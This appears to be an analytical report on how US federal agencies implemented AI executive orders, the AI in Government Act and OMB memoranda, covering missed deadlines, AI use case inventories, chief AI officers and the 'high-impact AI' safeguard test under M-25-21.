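| Order 13859 | 11 dated | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| | 12 undated | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Order 13960 | 11 dated | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| | 5 undated | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| AI in Government Act | 4 dated | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| | 2 undated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 26 dated | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| | 19 undated | 5 | 14 | 0 |

Even the corrected count is slightly uncertain. The methods section gives a missing national security memorandum as an example of a clear failure under the 2019 order, but the appendix lists only one failure for that order, and it is a different task.

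Lawrence and colleagues point out that agencies completed dated tasks more often than undated ones in the two executive orders, at 32% (7 of 22) versus 24% (4 of 17). The gap is small, and so is the number of tasks. Agencies completed none of the Act's four dated tasks, and including the Act brings the rates to 27% and 26%. On this evidence, dates made no difference to whether agencies did the work, though researchers have found that deadlines have a modest effect in federal rulemaking.

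Deadlines made failures easier to see. All seven confirmed failures were on tasks with deadlines, while 14 of the 19 undated tasks were unclear and none was a confirmed failure. This is partly a result of the method, since public records can almost never prove that an agency has not "considered" something.

Three of the four undated tasks that agencies completed from the executive orders concerned research budgets, and the government already published an annual supplement on computing research spending that could show the result. The only one from the Act was GSA's AI centre. The study's evidence for it is a Forbes article from August 2020, four months before Congress passed the Act, so GSA seems to have set up the centre before the Act required it.

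Some of the work counted as done was very late. A report to the president on cloud computing for AI research came out about 16 months after its deadline. OMB's guidance on regulating AI was about as late, and other agencies couldn't start on their own plans until they had it.

### Five plans out of 41

That guidance was OMB memorandum M-21-06, dated 17 November 2020, and it concerned AI in the private sector rather than the government's own. It offered ten principles for regulators and warned them against rules that would "needlessly hamper" innovation. Each agency had to report five things:

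- the statutes that let it regulate AI
- the AI-related information it was already collecting from the businesses it regulated
- any legal limits on collecting or sharing that information
- regulatory barriers to AI that outsiders had pointed out
- any regulations it was planning

OMB supplied a template, an email address for submissions, a due date of 17 May 2021 and the web address where each plan should appear, but its memorandum didn't explain which agencies had to write a plan.

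Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the White House committee and got no answer, so they made their own list of 41 agencies by combining cabinet-level bodies, the 19 independent regulators and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). By November 2022, a year and a half after the due date, five of the 41 had posted a plan.

The 12% figure depends heavily on which agencies are counted. The 41 include the Postal Regulatory Commission, which may never have had a reason to think about AI, and OMB, which was supposed to receive the plans. Counting only the executive departments gives 3 of 15, or 20%. That is still poor, and the missing departments include Transportation, which oversees aircraft and car safety.

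The five plans also differ widely. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed 11 statutes, 32 collections of information, 10 regulatory barriers and 4 planned actions. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. USAID also found nothing to report, and the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Veterans Affairs found no statute that let them regulate AI. HHS was therefore the only agency in the government to publish the name of a law it could use.

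The researchers doubt that every agency made a serious attempt, and for Energy that seems fair. But the memorandum asked for authorities "specifically governing" the regulation of AI, and hardly any American statute is specific about AI. An agency that read the question literally could honestly have answered "none". HHS also counted laws that might apply indirectly, and noted that two of its 11 don't mention AI. A reader comparing the plans therefore can't tell whether an agency that answered "none" lacked legal power, read the question narrowly or made little effort.

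The list of statutes seems never to have been completed. In 2024 Shaw, Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues found in *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, a set of proposals from two US policy groups, that agencies other than HHS had "generally failed to comply". They urged the White House to complete the list, more than five years after the original order started the process.

### Missing inventories

The inventories had a clearer starting point, because Order 13960 covered all agencies except those it exempted. The Chief Information Officers Council, a group of senior federal technology officials, issued instructions in autumn 2021. Agencies had until 22 March 2022 to upload their lists to an internal government site. The order then allowed 120 days to publish them, which would have given agencies until 20 July. The study treats March as the publication deadline, but its search began in late October,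 so the difference doesn't affect the result.

Lawrence and colleagues started with 278 bodies in a federal sourcebook of agencies and removed the exempt and defunct ones, leaving 220. They looked for each inventory at the official web address, through Google, through the agency's own search box and on the government's AI website.

An agency with no AI uses has none to publish, so the researchers repeated their analysis for narrower groups. One was agencies with more than 400 employees. The narrowest was the larger agencies with at least one AI use identified in a 2020 report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. Ho also co-wrote that report. The researchers counted each group twice, once with every sub-agency separate and once with sub-agencies included in their parent department.

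| Agencies | No inventory, sub-agencies counted separately | No inventory, parent bodies only |
|---|---|---|
| All that the order might cover | 168 of 220 (76%) | 61 of 78 (78%) |
| More than 400 employees | 78 of 125 (62%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Known to use AI | 23 of 49 (47%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

The bottom row is the most reliable. The 76% includes bodies that may have had no AI to list, so it is hard to interpret by itself. The 47% covers only agencies where the earlier report found AI uses in 2019. Some may have dropped those uses by 2022, but the researchers rechecked the 23 parent bodies and found only two doubtful cases. It is hard to read the order in a way that would justify nearly half of these agencies publishing nothing.

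The inventories that did appear varied widely in quality. The immigration service reported that a model for predicting rejected fingerprints could catch 98% of them and might have saved 42,763 repeat appointments in 2020. It also reported the drawback, which was retaking fingerprints in 11% of encounters. The FBI's entry on an AI system that ranks tips from the public had no performance figures. Both entries were acceptable because the order did not require performance figures.

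### One face-matching system and three gaps

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs the Traveler Verification Service, which matches photographs of travellers' faces when they enter or leave the country. CBP had published six privacy impact assessments and 13 shorter privacy analyses about its use of face matching at the border, built a public website about it and described its approach as "aggressively transparent". Homeland Security's inventory listed some of CBP's AI uses but not the Traveler Verification Service.

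The study doesn't explain the omission, and three gaps in the order make it hard for outsiders to work out the reason.

The order did not specify how to interpret a system's absence from an inventory. CBP may have decided that the system was too sensitive to list, though that would be odd for a system with its own website, or someone may have forgotten it. A missing inventory was also ambiguous, since neither the order nor the Council's instructions specified whether an agency with no AI had to file an empty list. Three bodies reported having no AI: NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Housing and Urban Development. According to the trade press, however, the housing department had introduced an AI tool against grant fraud in 2021. The AI in Government Act addressed the ambiguity by requiring an agency without AI to post a written statement to that effect, but that duty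 depended on the OMB memorandum, which hadn't come out.

The order also left open whether a parent department reports for its sub-agencies. Every inventory except NIST's was published at the parent level. The researchers credited a sub-agency if its parent listed at least one of its uses, so CBP gets credit even though its best-known system is missing. Some whole offices are missing too. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three of its offices, 34 of them from a single laboratory in Idaho. Its fossil energy office, which had publicized more than 60 AI projects in 2020, didn't appear at all. Probably nobody there was assigned to reply, but the published list doesn't show whether that's the reason.

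The borrowed definition of AI covered any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", which could include a good deal of ordinary software. Face matching is AI under any reading, so the definition can't justify the absence of CBP's face recognition at the border from the inventories, although one of the exemptions might. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the government's weather and oceans agency, listed 36 uses, mostly scientific research that the order arguably allowed it to leave out. The inventories therefore gave a misleading picture of how the government used AI.

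The exemption for common commercial products looks especially flawed in hindsight. Lawrence and colleagues finished their main search on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They note that an agency's reliance on ChatGPT could matter a great deal even though it is a common commercial product.

A central office could have closed all three gaps with a page of instructions. Instead, up to 220 agencies each had to work out whether and how the order covered them, and Kaplow counts this kind of repeated effort as a disadvantage of standards. The study's main recommendation is therefore that a central directive should name the agencies and sub-agencies it covers, define the AI it covers, and specify how to interpret an agency's failure to respond.

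### Vague orders or overstretched agencies

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of capacity, meaning staff, expertise and committed leadership, and say vagueness made the problem worse. They cite an estimate that fewer than 2% of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020 and 60% into industry. Large, well-established agencies also had higher publication rates. Of the 22 covered agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, 17 had published an inventory or declared that they had no AI uses.

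The best evidence for their view is the seven confirmed failures, four of which were by OMB and OPM. OMB owed a memorandum under the Act and a public roadmap under Order 13960, and OPM owed Congress a plan and then a job category with workforce estimates. A fifth failure involved the agencies' plans to follow OMB's memorandum, which they could hardly write before the memorandum existed. Vagueness can't explain these five failures, because there was no real doubt about who had to produce what, or by when.

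The Act's record of none out of four is therefore also weaker evidence than it looks, because two offices each missed a task and the later tasks depended on the earlier ones. That is too little to show that specific directives fail, or that statutes do worse than executive orders.

The other two failures involve the regulatory plans and the inventories, the tasks where the orders didn't make clear who or what they covered. Vagueness and lack of capacity would produce the same result here, and the study can't separate them. It also has no comparison group. The researchers acknowledge that agencies may miss deadlines just as often outside AI, and say that few comparable studies exist.

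Lack of capacity does not easily explain why some agencies did badly. The Department of Energy runs national laboratories that employ many people who understand AI, yet it wrote "None" five times in its plan. Listing the software an agency uses takes staff time, but not advanced expertise in machine learning. The agencies that did well seem to have had their own reasons for doing so. HHS was already writing an AI strategy. NOAA was seeking more money for its work, and the researchers suggest that a long list of AI projects may have helped its case.

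The researchers raise the possibility that timing also mattered. President Trump signed Order 13960 a month after losing an election, and the Act became law a few weeks before he left office, so officials might reasonably have expected the next president to want something different. The one confirmed failure under the 2019 order fits this explanation. Most of that order's deadlines fell while Trump was still president, but the regulatory plans came due in May 2021, four months into the Biden administration.

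The study's biggest limitation is that it relied only on public records. Many of the 26 unclear tasks may have been finished without being announced, so 27% is the minimum share completed. The count also gives every task the same weight. Publishing the inventories counts as one failed task out of 45, even though 17 parent bodies had published one, and a missing workforce estimate counts the same.

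### What changed after the study appeared

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published an earlier version of the work, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, as a white paper on 20 December 2022. Over roughly the next six months, at least eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation: the Departments of Education, Housing and Urban Development, the Interior, the Treasury and Transportation, along with GSA, OPM and the Small Business Administration. Interior and Transportation were already among the agencies with inventories, so theirs were probably additions.

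A shortage of capacity alone doesn't easily explain this, because these agencies didn't hire many machine learning experts in half a year. More likely, someone senior noticed the gap or feared that a journalist would. The researchers acknowledge that their paper may have prompted some of it. They also note that all but one of the late publishers they knew of came under the 1990 Act, which gave OMB more authority over agencies' finances, and they take this as a sign that White House pressure matters a lot.

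In July 2023 the researchers still marked Housing and Urban Development and the Small Business Administration as non-compliant, even though both had published something, because there was strong evidence that both used AI.

Congress put the inventories into statute in a defence bill that became law three days after the white paper appeared. The same law also covered the memorandum that OMB had owed since October 2021, which was by then 14 months late. The law's text, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*, lists what OMB's director must consider when writing the memorandum, including the principles in Order 13960. OMB issued guidance on agencies' own use of AI in March 2024, after another president had signed a new order.

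## The 2023 US executive order and its dated tasks

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order was 110 pages long, according to a one-year review by Brookings (2024), and covered biological weapons, tenant screening and visas for engineers, among other subjects. The earlier directives had often left agencies to guess whether a task was theirs, but this one usually named a responsible official and set a deadline.

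### 150 tasks

*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, divides the order into 150 requirements. Of these, 108 (72%) had a deadline, nearly always within a year, and more than 50 federal bodies had to lead on at least one requirement. Other counts differ because there is no agreed way to split a long sentence into tasks. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, gives the number only as more than 100.

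The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is most exact in clauses like the one that gave the Secretary of the Treasury 150 days to issue a public report on how financial institutions should manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks. That clause settles all five points, since the published report is also proof that the task was done. Treasury published it on 27 March 2024, a day early.

Other parts were looser. About 90% of the safety tasks had a date, but only half of those on workers and on privacy did.

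### Three ways to count

On the order's first anniversary, the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed on schedule every action due that year, more than a hundred in all. One contributor to the Brookings review wrote that agencies had completed all 150 requirements, which the White House had not claimed.

Two outside groups, Stanford HAI and GAO, checked parts of the record. Stanford HAI looked for public evidence, other than the White House's own statements, that each task was complete. Its *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) covers the first 90 days, and its *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* gives the total at 180 days. GAO asked agencies for documents and interviewed officials.

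| Who counted | Which tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White House, October 2024 | All those due in the first year | All done on schedule |
| Stanford HAI, day 90 | 21 that were due and that the White House called done | 11 confirmed, 8 in progress, 2 not verifiable |
| Stanford HAI, day 180 | 69 that were due and that the White House called done | 49 confirmed (71%) |
| GAO, September 2024 | 13 on AI management and hiring, due by March 2024 | All 13 fully implemented |

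Agencies could complete some tasks without leaving a public trace, so the 20-task gap between the White House and Stanford HAI does not mean that agencies had failed at those tasks. For example, the Department of Transportation was supposed to direct several of its councils to give advice on AI, and the researchers could find nothing about it beyond the White House fact sheet.

The White House and outside trackers sometimes disagreed about what counted as finishing a task. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require companies developing the most powerful AI models to report on their training plans and safety tests. Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker lists the White House status as "implemented" but the outside status as "in progress", because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to report and the reporting was supposed to continue indefinitely.

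GAO found all 13 tasks in its sample complete, but the sample favored that result because it included only tasks with clear deliverables. Two of the tasks asked officials only to "consider" something, and GAO could check these more easily than outsiders because it could ask to see the paperwork.

GAO also counted tasks as "fully implemented" when agencies finished them late. The General Services Administration had until January 2024 to write a framework for deciding which new technologies should go first through the government's cloud security review, but it issued the final version on 27 June. The White House had reported every 90-day action complete in January, so it was presumably counting a draft.

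Nobody outside government checked the full first year task by task. Stanford HAI last updated its task statuses in June 2024, so the claim of "more than one hundred" actions relies on what agencies told the White House.

### Chief AI officers and compliance plans

The best outside evidence concerns two duties that applied across the government. Both came from memorandum M-24-10, which OMB issued under the order on 28 March 2024. It gave each agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer and 180 days, until 24 September, to publish either a compliance plan or a statement that it did not use the kinds of AI the memorandum covered. The memorandum also set safeguards for agencies' riskier uses of AI.

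Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) searched for both at 266 agencies and sub-agencies until 20 October 2024. They reported the results in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a Stanford white paper for the Administrative Conference of the United States.

| Agencies | Named an officer publicly | Published a plan or statement | Published it on time |
|---|---|---|---|
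| The 24 under the Chief Financial Officers Act | 24 | 24 | 19 |
| 11 other agencies with 1,000 or more employees | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| All the rest | 47 of 231 (20%) | 25 of about 51 (49%) | Not given |

The bottom row is a rough figure derived from the paper's totals, because its 231 bodies include many bureaus inside large departments that may never have needed their own officer. The paper notes some ambiguity about this. OMB also did not specify whether a bureau had to file its own plan, and 173 smaller bodies relied on a parent body's plan. Order 13960 had left the same question open for the AI inventories in 2020.

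Among executive departments, all 15 published a plan this time, against 3 of 15 under the 2019 order.

The researchers scored the 42 plans against 18 criteria from OMB's template, which they had to reconstruct from sentences that appeared word for word in different agencies' plans. Nearly all the plans (37) mentioned an internal body to govern AI, but only 14 explained how that body would achieve what the agency expected of it. On generative AI, 25 agencies had written internal guidance, 14 described safeguards and 9 explained how the safeguards worked. Agencies that count equally as having published a plan took different approaches. The Social Security Administration had blocked general staff access to outside generative AI services, while the State Department let staff use generative AI but required a person to review everything it produced.

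Of the 80 chief AI officers whom agencies had named, 71 already held another post, typically chief information officer or chief data officer, and only the Justice Department appointed someone from outside government. Some officers defended holding two posts as practical, given the short deadline and small budgets. An agency would probably have struggled to recruit an outside expert in 60 days, although agencies had known since the order that the job was coming. One interviewee thought the council of chief AI officers had too little knowledge of AI.

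Wang and colleagues also read the agencies' budget requests for fiscal year 2025. About a third (94 of 266) mentioned AI work, and 60 gave it a separate line. The Defense Department asked for $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer. Other agencies' requests for their chief AI officers' operations averaged $270,000, enough for perhaps one or two senior staff. In its plan, the Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded".

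The budget evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The president sent that budget to Congress on 11 March 2024, more than two weeks before M-24-10 was final, so agencies had only the order and a draft to work from. The paper acknowledges that some of the money may also sit inside general technology budgets. It also acknowledges a bigger problem, which is that it could check whether agencies complied but not whether compliance did any good. Its interviews suggested that the focus on risk paperwork and short deadlines was encouraging a culture of "compliance theater".

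### Reports or safeguards

Critics made a similar complaint about the whole order. An advocacy group quoted by Axios (2024) described agencies as hard at work on "guidelines, memos, and reports". In the Brookings review, Nicol Turner Lee wrote that the order lacked the enforcement needed to protect civil rights consistently, and Courtney Radsch argued that it did little about the power of a few large technology companies.

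The order's text mostly supports them. Sections 4.1 to 4.4, on safety and security, contain about 17 clauses with deadlines. Nearly all of them call for guidelines, assessments, plans, studies, pilot projects or draft rules. One gave Commerce a deadline to impose a reporting requirement on AI developers, and another applied to laboratories through the conditions on their research grants.

The order's clause on cloud computing gave Commerce 90 days to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models. Commerce published a proposal in January 2024, and the White House marked the task as implemented, even though proposed rules are not binding and no cloud company had to report anyone.

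A president could demand little else in 90 days, since even a quick regulation tends to take more than a year. The White House said developers had reported the results of their safety tests and their plans for training powerful models to Commerce. M-24-10 also constrained agencies, at least on paper.

### Whether the detail did it

Researchers could confirm completion of 27% of the tasks in the three earlier directives and 71% of those due in the first 180 days of the 2023 order. The drafting may explain the difference, but the figures alone don't establish this.

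M-24-10 does not fit that explanation. Every agency got the same text with the same dates, but all 24 of the largest published a plan, compared with 6 of the next 11 and about half of the rest. The wording therefore did not cause the differences. The AI in Government Act was also exact, and agencies missed all four of its dated tasks. A December 2025 order on state AI laws may be a newer example. It required a Commerce Department review and Federal Trade Commission guidance by 11 March 2026, and neither had appeared by late April, according to an Axios report relayed by Aesop Academy (2026). That account is second-hand, and the work may exist unpublished.

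The choice of dates may make the agencies' record of meeting deadlines look better than it should. Stanford HAI suggested in 2023 that the short deadlines might reflect work already under way. If so, the drafters gave early dates to tasks that agencies were about to finish anyway.

White House attention is the main rival explanation. According to a White House statement of January 2024, Bruce Reed, the president's deputy chief of staff, convened a council of top officials from across the government on the day the statement reported the 90-day results. Four more progress statements followed within the year. Congress had also held hearings after the Stanford study of the earlier directives, so agencies knew that someone was likely to check their work.

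Staffing probably mattered less at first. The order itself started the government's drive to hire AI specialists, so few of the new hires could have been in place for the January 2024 deadlines. The government had hired more than 200 by July, according to the White House, and over 250 by October.

Attention from senior officials looks like the stronger cause, and the detailed instructions made it easy for them to follow up. A deputy chief of staff with a list of names and dates can find out in an afternoon who is late, but can't do that with an instruction to "prioritize". We can't tell from the record how much either would have achieved alone, because most of the tasks that outsiders checked had both.

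### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office and three days after Stanford published the white paper. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists Order 14110 in one line among the 78 Biden administration actions it revokes.

That line did not cancel what agencies had already produced. The revoking order directed two White House officials to review all such work and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". It also left intact the authority agencies had by law. What happened to each product then depended on the authority behind it.

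| Product | What it rested on | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers' reports to Commerce | The order, plus a draft rule | Lapsed |
| Reporting by cloud companies | A draft rule under an older national emergency | The emergency continued, the order's instruction ended |
| Chief AI officers | OMB memorandum | OMB replaced the memorandum and kept the officers |
| AI use case inventories | An Act of Congress | Continued |
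| US AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department's own decision | Commerce renamed it and kept it |
| Treasury's report for banks | A finished document | Nothing left to revoke |

The reporting requirement for developers was the most fragile. Commerce had proposed a regulation for quarterly reports in September 2024, and it was still a proposal the following January. The cloud rule was slightly more secure. President Trump's letter to Congress, published as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), confirmed that the 2015 emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which the order had invoked, was still in effect, so a later president could use the same powers again.

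The inventories survived because the law required them, but the chief AI officers survived even though no statute did. FedScoop's *Stanford report*, a news story from the week of the revocation, pointed out that the role had never been controversial and that members of both parties had proposed writing it into law. GAO records that OMB issued two new memoranda on using and buying AI after the revocation. One, M-25-21, told agencies to keep or name a chief AI officer within 60 days. The new administration wanted faster adoption of AI and could use an official in each agency to push for it.

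The AI Safety Institute also survived the revocation of Order 14110. The order had not created the institute. The Commerce Department announced it two days after the signing to help carry out the order, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

Order 14110 was vulnerable because of its legal form and its association with one president. A president can revoke an executive order of any length with a single line. Biden left Trump's two much vaguer AI orders in force for four years, while Trump had said before the election that he would revoke this one. The order's detail may have made it slightly easier to undo, since reviewers could use the White House's own progress statements as a list of what to look for.

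The dates probably helped more than they hurt. They pushed most of the work into the first year, so agencies finished reports and guidelines before anyone could stop them. Steps that depended on earlier steps did worse. The order gave Homeland Security 180 days to build AI safety into its guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, and gave other officials 240 days from the completion of those guidelines to take steps towards making them mandatory. Even with Homeland Security on schedule, the second deadline fell in late December 2024, about four weeks before the order ended.

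## "High-impact AI": agencies decide which of their systems need safeguards

Revoking the 2023 order did not cancel OMB memorandum M-24-10, which contained the safeguards for agencies' riskier AI systems. OMB replaced it ten weeks later, on 3 April 2025, with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memorandum lists seven safeguards, sets a deadline for them, and orders agencies to stop using any "high-impact" system that lacks them. These requirements are fairly specific, but their scope is vague because each agency decides which of its own systems are high-impact.

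### The test, the safeguards and the ways out

A system is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on civil rights, privacy, access to housing or credit, government benefits, health, critical infrastructure, or another area OMB lists. An agency therefore has to judge how much a decision depends on the AI and how much the decision matters. OMB did not define "principal", but it said that a system can qualify whether or not a human oversees the decision.

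OMB also listed 15 kinds of use it presumes to be high-impact. They include patient diagnosis, face matching by law enforcement, robots that could seriously injure someone, screening of applicants for federal jobs, and fraud detection in government services. An official who thinks a listed system doesn't meet the definition must put that in writing and notify the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse the decision. The agency must publish a summary of each determination. According to the main text, OMB sees the paperwork only on request, but the table of deadlines at the end lists annual reporting of determinations to OMB.

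The sentence that introduces the list applies the presumption only to listed uses in which the AI already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An official could read this to mean that a system failing the test was never presumed high-impact, so the agency would have nothing to document or publish.

For a high-impact system, the agency must:

- test it before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks
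- write an impact assessment
- monitor it afterwards for poor performance and harm, "where feasible"
- train the people who operate it
- maintain human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases"
- give the people it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
- let users and the public submit feedback, "where appropriate"

The impact assessment is the most specific of these. It has seven required parts, including a summary of the data, a comparison with how the agency already does the job, comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk. The testing requirement is looser because OMB set no pass mark, and it is hard to think of one that would suit both a chatbot and a tool for reading breast scans.

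Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices or "safely discontinue" the system. They could also avoid some or all of the practices in three ways.

| Way out | Who decides | What the agency needs | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determine that a listed use is not high-impact | "An appropriate agency official" | Written documentation | The chief AI officer, OMB on request, and the public through a summary |
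| Call it a pilot | The chief AI officer | "Limited scale and duration", and a choice for participants "when possible" | The agency keeps a central record |
| Waive a practice | The chief AI officer, who can't delegate the decision | A risk assessment showing that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, with a new certification every year | OMB within 30 days, and the public through a summary |

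OMB did not say how many people or months a "limited" pilot could involve. A waiver takes the most work and gets the most scrutiny, while a determination takes much less work and exempts a system from all seven practices.

### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

M-24-10, which OMB titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), had two categories of AI. "Safety-impacting" AI could endanger such things as life, the environment or infrastructure. "Rights-impacting" AI affected civil rights, equal opportunities or access to government services, and came with extra duties. M-25-21 merged the two into one category with one set of practices.

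Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared the two texts in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* and found more continuity than they expected from a new administration. Friedler had contributed to the Biden memorandum while working in the White House. The definition of AI was unchanged, the systems covered were largely the same, and agencies still had to stop using a system that did not meet the requirements. The text shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700.

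Some of the third that OMB cut was substantive. M-24-10 required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and to let people choose a human alternative where practicable. M-25-21 requires neither, except that people in a pilot should be able to opt out when possible. The words "equity" and "bias" are gone, and the monitoring duty now refers to violations of law, while the old text also covered "harmful bias" that might be legal. OMB also removed election systems and many education uses, such as detecting cheating, from the presumed categories. An agency could still find that one of these meets the definition, but the memo no longer presumes that it does.

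The effect of other cuts is less clear. M-24-10 required agencies to measure an AI system's benefits or, where they couldn't, to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. M-25-21 requires only an assessment of benefits "as compared to existing agency processes". Friedler and Selbst think this change could weaken the requirement or just simplify the text, since M-24-10 also had to explain to agencies what an assessment was.

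The "principal basis" test has attracted the most criticism. OMB already used "a principal basis" in both of its 2024 definitions, but some accounts treat the test as new. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study of the inventories, describes a change from systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes to systems that are the principal basis for them. The looser phrase came from the presumption, which is the part that changed.

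| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| When OMB presumes a listed use needs safeguards | The AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | The AI is a principal basis for the decision |
| Who can rebut the presumption | Only the chief AI officer | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer |
| Evidence needed | A risk assessment of that system in its context | Written documentation |
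| Report to OMB | Within 30 days | On request |
| If conditions change | The chief AI officer must reassess | The chief AI officer may reassess |
| Extra time | Up to one year, once | None |
| Deadline for the practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

An agency could use the same argument to escape the safeguards under either memorandum, but the 2024 one, M-24-10, required a more senior official to make it, with more evidence. M-25-21 has stricter rules on extensions, but its deadline was 16 months after the old one, so an agency that had missed the first date effectively got a longer extension than M-24-10 would have allowed.

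### One fraud score, two answers

The result of the test depends heavily on the official who applies it. In an invented example, a benefits agency uses a model to score 500,000 claims a month for signs of fraud. The agency sends the 5,000 highest-scoring claims to investigators, who check pay records, call employers and stop payment on 2,000 of them.

One official could call the system high-impact because fraud detection is on OMB's list and losing a benefit is a material effect. The score also determines who is at risk of losing benefits, because nobody investigates the other 495,000 claims. A system can qualify even when humans oversee the decision, so the investigators' role doesn't rule this one out.

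Another official could reach the opposite conclusion from the same pages. Investigators stop payments based on what they find in the pay records, and they clear 3,000 of the 5,000 people the model flagged. OMB acknowledges in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in a listed category without its output being a principal basis for the decision.

The two officials disagree about which decision counts. The score is one of several inputs to the decision to stop a payment, but it is nearly the only input to the decision to open an investigation. In the second case, the question is whether an investigation has a "significant effect" by itself. It probably does if the agency freezes payments while it investigates, but it may not if the claimant never finds out.

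The second answer would look weak if investigators had five minutes per file and stopped payment on 4,900 of the 5,000. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, because investigators would also agree with a very accurate score. A better check would be to give investigators some files without the scores and see whether their decisions changed. M-25-21 does not require the official to run such a check before signing the determination.

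The agency has to carry out all seven practices under the first answer and publish a short summary under the second. M-24-10 would have made the second answer harder to reach, since the score plainly influences the outcome and the chief AI officer would have had to send OMB the supporting evidence. If the agency had accepted the rights-impacting label, it would also have had to notify claimants when the AI's use led to a decision against them.

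### What agencies labelled

Agencies report their high-impact labels in the AI use case inventories, which still leave out the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. For 2025, Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies, 69% more than in 2024.

Agencies labelled 445 of their 2025 uses (12.3%) high-impact, compared with 351 (16.5%) labelled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425. NASA attributed the increase to new reporting of research uses rather than a change in how much AI it used. The longer list explains only part of the fall in the share, because the 2025 figure would be about 14% without NASA.

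Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who did the study, made a better comparison by matching more than 1,000 uses by agency and name from one year to the next. Of those with a label in 2024, 175 kept it after the memorandum changed and 32 lost it, while 8 others gained one. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and some of the downgraded tools triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The matching misses any system that an agency renamed, and some agencies don't give their uses the permanent identifiers that would solve this.

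Similar tools got different labels. Two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security read the test in opposite ways:

- Immigration and Customs Enforcement determined that uses were not high-impact when the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision.
- Customs and Border Protection labelled such uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the "sole basis" for its decisions.

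Customs and Border Protection seems closer to the text. OMB wrote "a principal basis", which allows a decision to have more than one.

Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, but only one labelled it high-impact. Prisons have used PATTERN to help determine who is eligible for early release, and M-25-21 lists determinations about recidivism among the uses presumed to be high-impact. The other office's decision is hard to defend unless it uses the tool for something else, and its entry gives no details showing that it does.

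Differences between whole departments are harder to judge. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had the longest inventory but labelled very little of it high-impact, while the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had the most high-impact uses in the government. Some difference makes sense, because the VA runs hospitals and much of HHS's work is research, regulation and grants. But Brookings counted 89 health and medical uses in the HHS inventory, so its low number of high-impact uses still needs explaining.

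In all, agencies put 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not", about one for every four they labelled high-impact. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Friedler said the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole, and suggested asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would be easier to apply, but it would cover far more systems, including any assistant that drafts a paragraph for a caseworker.

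### The April 2026 deadline

In the 2025 inventories, more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some required information about safeguards. Brookings counted a safeguard as missing if the agency listed it as in process. Agencies began publishing these inventories in January 2026, so much of the information predates the deadline.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compares updated inventories with the answers reporters got after contacting 28 agencies around 3 April. The VA claimed full compliance and had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact systems, which include aids for reading colonoscopies. It had also withdrawn four systems from use. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. It had one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from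 documents.

Other claims did not match the records. NASA told reporters that its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed an unfinished monitoring plan and no completed independent review. The State Department had two high-impact systems left and gave no information about appeals for either. The General Services Administration said it had not needed to terminate any system for non-compliance, but its inventory did not sort systems by risk.

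The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services neither replied nor posted updates. Homeland Security's high-impact systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph someone and search for a biometric match. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain some of the silence, but agencies had known about similar practices since March 2024.

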